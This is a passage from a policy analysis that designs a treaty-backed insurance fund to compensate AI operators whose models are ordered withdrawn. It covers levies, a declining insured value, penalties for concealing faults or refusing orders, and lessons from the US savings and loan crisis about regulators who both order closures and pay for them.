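| Later levies on all ten operators | 2,500 | 348 |
| Treaty authority and its member states | 348 | 0 |

If the four operators that lost their models couldn't pay the levies, the public share would rise to $1,348 million. It would rise by another $1,000 million if the returned chips sold for half their expected value, which could easily happen with four operators' chips on the market at once.

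Member states would also have to advance much more than they would end up paying. The four operators are owed $6,480 million in cash before the fund has sold any chips or collected any levies. Premiums and reserves supply $1,632 million, so the treaty authority needs a credit line of about $4,850 million. Without it, operators would wait years for their money and have good reason to fight the orders.

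### Levies and the last-resort layer

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, treaty bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, already collect levies from industry. Companies must contribute to the main fund if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year (IOPC Funds, 2023). That fund has 122 member states (Comité Maritime International, *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*).

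The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* puts the IOPC levies agreed in November 2025 at £34.5 million. The AI levy could reach $500 million a year, about ten times as much, and only ten companies would pay it.

A flat levy would also do nothing to encourage care. Trout argues that compensation funds financed by a fixed tax, such as the US fund for oil spills, create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation. The AI fund should therefore base each operator's share on recent independent tests of its models. It should not count past withdrawals, because that would give operators another reason to fight withdrawal orders.

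Member states could divide the final layer according to how much licensed computing power each one hosts. A country with 60% of that computing power would pay $209 million of the $348 million, or $809 million of the $1,348 million. Each country would then pay in proportion to its benefit from the industry, but the country with the most influence over AI companies would have the strongest financial reason to oppose withdrawals. An equal split would weaken that reason but charge countries that have no operators.

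One compromise is to charge every member a small basic share and divide the rest according to computing power. The oil funds offer a partial precedent. IOPC Funds (2025) explains that a member state can owe contributions on up to one million tonnes of oil if few or no companies there have to contribute. Shipowners and oil receivers have also agreed to take corrective measures if a ten-year review finds that either group has borne more than 60% of the cost of claims.

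Operators should pay for the public guarantee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the US government's backstop for terrorism insurance as a plain subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. If the AI guarantee had a 1% chance a year of costing $1,348 million, a fair annual fee would be about $13 million, or $1.3 million per operator. The fee looks low only because the assumed chance is 1%, and at 5% it would be $67 million.

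Trout also recommends that a public AI indemnity programme either expire or pass more of the risk to companies over time. In this scheme, member states could lower their guarantee as the prepaid reserve grew. A fixed expiry date would be riskier because operators might delay withdrawing a model if they expected better terms later, or press for an early order just before the guarantee ended.

### Insured value that falls as a model ages

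An operator shouldn't make money when the authority withdraws an obsolete model. Suppose the insured income falls evenly from $1,500 million at launch to zero after 24 months, and the chips lose $100 million of value a year. After 18 months, the remaining income is worth $375 million and the chips $350 million, for a total of $725 million. If the policy still paid the original $1,620 million, the operator would gain $895 million from a withdrawal.

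The insured value therefore falls on the same schedule, and the deductible stays at 10% of it. The policy always pays 81% of the insured value, which is $587 million after 18 months. Premiums fall in proportion.

A schedule agreed at launch can still be too generous. Suppose a rival's model has taken most of the customers by month 18, so the remaining income is worth only $200 million. Counting the chips, the operator would give up $550 million in a withdrawal and receive $587 million. At an 81% payment rate, the operator profits from a withdrawal whenever the insured value is more than about 23% above the true value.

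The policy should therefore pay on the schedule or on recent earnings, whichever gives the lower value. Auditors could take the last three months of income, subtract the costs that would stop with the model, and project the result over the rest of the schedule. In the example, the insured value falls to $550 million and the payment to $446 million, so the operator loses $104 million. Auditors should ignore sales to connected companies, which the operator could use to inflate its earnings. Cover for lost income should end on any retirement date the operator has announced.

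A new model has almost no earnings against which to check a forecast. Fable 5, for example, had only three days of sales. For the first three months, the policy could pay 60% of the scheduled value instead of 81%. The operator would then profit from a withdrawal only if the forecast were more than two-thirds too high. But it would bear more of any real loss, which would give it more reason to resist a withdrawal soon after launch.

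### Hidden faults, refusals and appeals

Operators must report serious test failures to the fund within ten days. A reported fault remains covered, even if it leads to a withdrawal months later. An operator that knowingly hides a fault loses its whole claim and must repay any money it has received.

After a permanent withdrawal, the fund pays the operator 80% of the claim, or $1,296 million, within 30 days of confirming that the model is offline and the chips are under control. It pays the other $324 million a year later if investigators have examined the operator's records and found no concealment.

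As with the smaller policy discussed earlier, the threat of losing the claim discourages concealment only if the chance of detection is at least 19%. If the chance is 10%, deterrence also requires a fine of $1.8 billion. Few companies could pay that, so improving inspections and rewarding employees who report hidden faults would probably work better.

An operator that keeps its model running after the deadline loses 5% of its claim a day. For a new model, that is $81 million a day, far more than the roughly $2 million a day the model earns. The authority can also suspend the operator's other hardware licences. The operator may challenge the order in court, but only while the model is offline.

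Insurance against fines could weaken these rules. *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Beazley's new add-ons include one for regulatory penalties. Business Quarter describes it as cover for unintentional breaches, so it probably wouldn't pay for an open refusal. The hardware licence should still forbid operators from insuring against fines for concealment or refusal.

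Temporary orders need a different deductible. A 90-day suspension of a new model costs the operator about $185 million in income, which is less than the normal deductible, so the operator would receive nothing. The policy instead has a 14-day waiting period and then pays 90% of the insured daily income. The operator receives $141 million and bears the remaining $44 million. The authority seals the operator's chips but does not take ownership of them.

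After 180 days offline, the operator can choose to treat the withdrawal as permanent, surrender the chips and claim the model's remaining value, minus what it has already received for those days. This prevents the authority from avoiding a large payment by extending a temporary order indefinitely. The cap based on earnings limits how much an operator can gain by using this option to abandon a failing model.

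If a court overturns an order, the operator can relaunch the model and keep the payment for its time offline. For example, if a permanent order takes effect at launch and the court cancels it six months later, the rules for temporary orders apply, and the operator keeps $312 million of its $1,296 million and returns $984 million. It also gets back its chips or equivalent ones, so the fund should lease out surrendered chips during an appeal rather than sell them.

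The operator lost $375 million in income during the six months offline, of which $63 million remains uncovered. The treaty's general budget should pay this, since the operator has shown that the order was unlawful. If the money came from the budget of the officials who issue orders, they might hesitate to act in urgent cases where the evidence is incomplete.

### Insurers with a reason to oppose withdrawals

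A private insurer that took on the whole net claim of $1,120 million would have more reason than the operator to fight an order. In the lobbying model, the insurer would spend $62 million and the operator $41 million. Splitting the claim equally among 23 insurers would remove the reason for any of them to lobby alone, but it might be hard to find that many for such an unfamiliar risk.

Trout considers a similar objection to liability insurance, that insurers would lobby to limit their clients' liability. He cites a study of major US changes to liability law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. But in those disputes, lawyers for injured people opposed the insurers. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI model usually don't know they are at risk, so they are less likely to organise.

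The fund's contracts could let insurers dispute whether a policy covers a loss but forbid them to pay for challenges to the withdrawal order. Insurers would also have to report any serious fault they find to the regulator. In the United States, a complete ban on lobbying would probably conflict with the right to petition the government, so the contracts should at least require insurers to disclose all contact with officials about a pending case.

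### An authority that both orders and pays

If the treaty authority both runs the fund and orders withdrawals, each withdrawal worsens the authority's own finances. The fund begins the year with $1,632 million in reserves and premiums. One withdrawal leaves $512 million, so a second would create a shortfall of $608 million. Officials who had to collect that money from operators or governments would have a reason to ask for more tests while the dangerous model stayed in service.

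The US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is a costly example of this conflict. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, specialised in home mortgages. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board both regulated them and controlled the insurance fund that protected their depositors. By the end of 1982, high interest rates had made 415 thrifts insolvent. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion.

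The board let many of them stay open and weakened its capital and accounting rules. Owners with little of their own money left to lose made riskier loans. The final cost was about $160 billion, including $132 billion from taxpayers. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) cites an estimate that delayed closures accounted for $66 billion, in 1990 dollars. Most research supported the view that the delays made the crisis worse, though one study found that they were not particularly costly.

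The empty fund was one of several reasons for the delay. Many officials believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The industry also had considerable influence in Congress. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a lack of money can discourage a regulator from acting, but it doesn't show how much shorter the delay would have been with a full fund.

GAO's *Solutions to Thrift Problems*, a 1989 report by the US government's auditors, recommended taking the thrift insurance fund out of the board's control. An AI treaty could similarly separate the safety board that orders withdrawals from the insurance fund, which would have its own managers and budget. The FDIC, which insured commercial banks, was already independent of the agencies that licensed them. It closed failing savings banks more readily than the thrift regulator closed thrifts, but it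 also had more money and better-paid examiners, so independence may not have been the main reason. Separation would also do little good if the same governments controlled both bodies and worried about the cost.

**Prepaid money.** The thrift fund had about 25% of what it needed in 1982. The AI fund would have 36% of the net claims for four models, which isn't much better. Prepaying the whole amount would take $385 million from each operator instead of $100 million. If that money could earn 8% elsewhere, tying it up would cost each operator about $31 million a year, or about half the premium. A cheaper alternative is for member states to deposit part of their guarantee and make the rest available automatically, without a new vote. The FDIC concluded that an insurance fund needs "real reserves, not just federal guarantees".

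Operators might also fight to keep the reserve small. In 1986 and 1987, the thrift industry opposed attempts to refill its insurance fund, and the delay made the problem worse. The treaty should therefore fix the minimum reserve before any operator has a model under investigation.

The safety board could make its decisions without knowing how much money the fund has. This might work for a fund that handles thousands of small claims in secret, but with ten operators, everyone would know about the last withdrawal, and a board member could estimate the balance in a few minutes. Hiding the balance would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that the fund was running out of money.

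A rule that requires action is more promising. After the thrift crisis, Congress introduced "prompt corrective action", which limits regulators' discretion when a bank has too little capital. For AI, the safety board could be required to order a withdrawal if independent testers confirm a listed danger and the operator doesn't fix it within 14 days. The board could decline only if it published its reasons, with security-sensitive details removed.

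Such a rule works better for known dangers than for new ones, so the board would still need discretion in unfamiliar cases. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack is also harder to measure than a bank's capital, and operators would lobby over the list of dangers and the tests. The rule can therefore reduce the conflict of interest, but the board would still need adequate funding.

### Newcomers, state-owned operators and countries outside the treaty

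A company entering the market with a $2,000 million model would pay $163 million in its first year, including its contribution to the reserve. A start-up with a $200 million model should pay a tenth of that. Trout suggests scaling compulsory AI cover to a company's level of activity if the duty extends to smaller developers. Some costs, such as safety inspections, would be harder to scale down. A $5 million inspection would equal 0.25% of the larger model's value but 2.5% of the smaller one's, so the fund could pay for inspections out of everyone's premiums.

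Established operators might also use the fund to keep out competitors, for example by demanding tests that only they could afford. The treaty authority should set the admission rules and publish the premium formula. The fund would have to accept any company that met the safety conditions, since refusing a company would also deny that company chips.

A government could reimburse a state-owned operator for its retained loss, which would remove the company's incentive to take care. It might also treat its own operator more gently than private ones. State-owned operators should at least pay the same premiums and levies as private companies. The oil funds already charge government bodies and state-owned companies on the same basis as private ones. If a government uses a model only for its own work, there is no income to insure, so the policy should cover only the chips.

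No government should vote on an order against an operator it owns. That rule would be hard to apply under MIRI's draft treaty, whose council begins with only the United States and China. If either had to abstain, its main rival would decide the case alone. An independent safety board with experts from several countries would be easier to trust.

Operators might move to countries outside the treaty to avoid the premium, which in the first year is about 8% of the $750 million that the example model earns annually. Member states could respond by refusing to export chips to countries that don't apply equivalent rules. They could also require insurance for any model sold in their markets, wherever its operator is based, as port states do for ships under the Bunkers Convention.

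A foreign operator could then join the fund for its sales in member countries. The fund should not insure the operator's income elsewhere, because the authority couldn't make it switch the model off there or check its chips. When a member's model was withdrawn, customers outside the treaty could still move to an uninsured foreign rival. The member would have to bear that loss of market position itself, so the scheme would reduce resistance less if major AI countries stayed outside the treaty.
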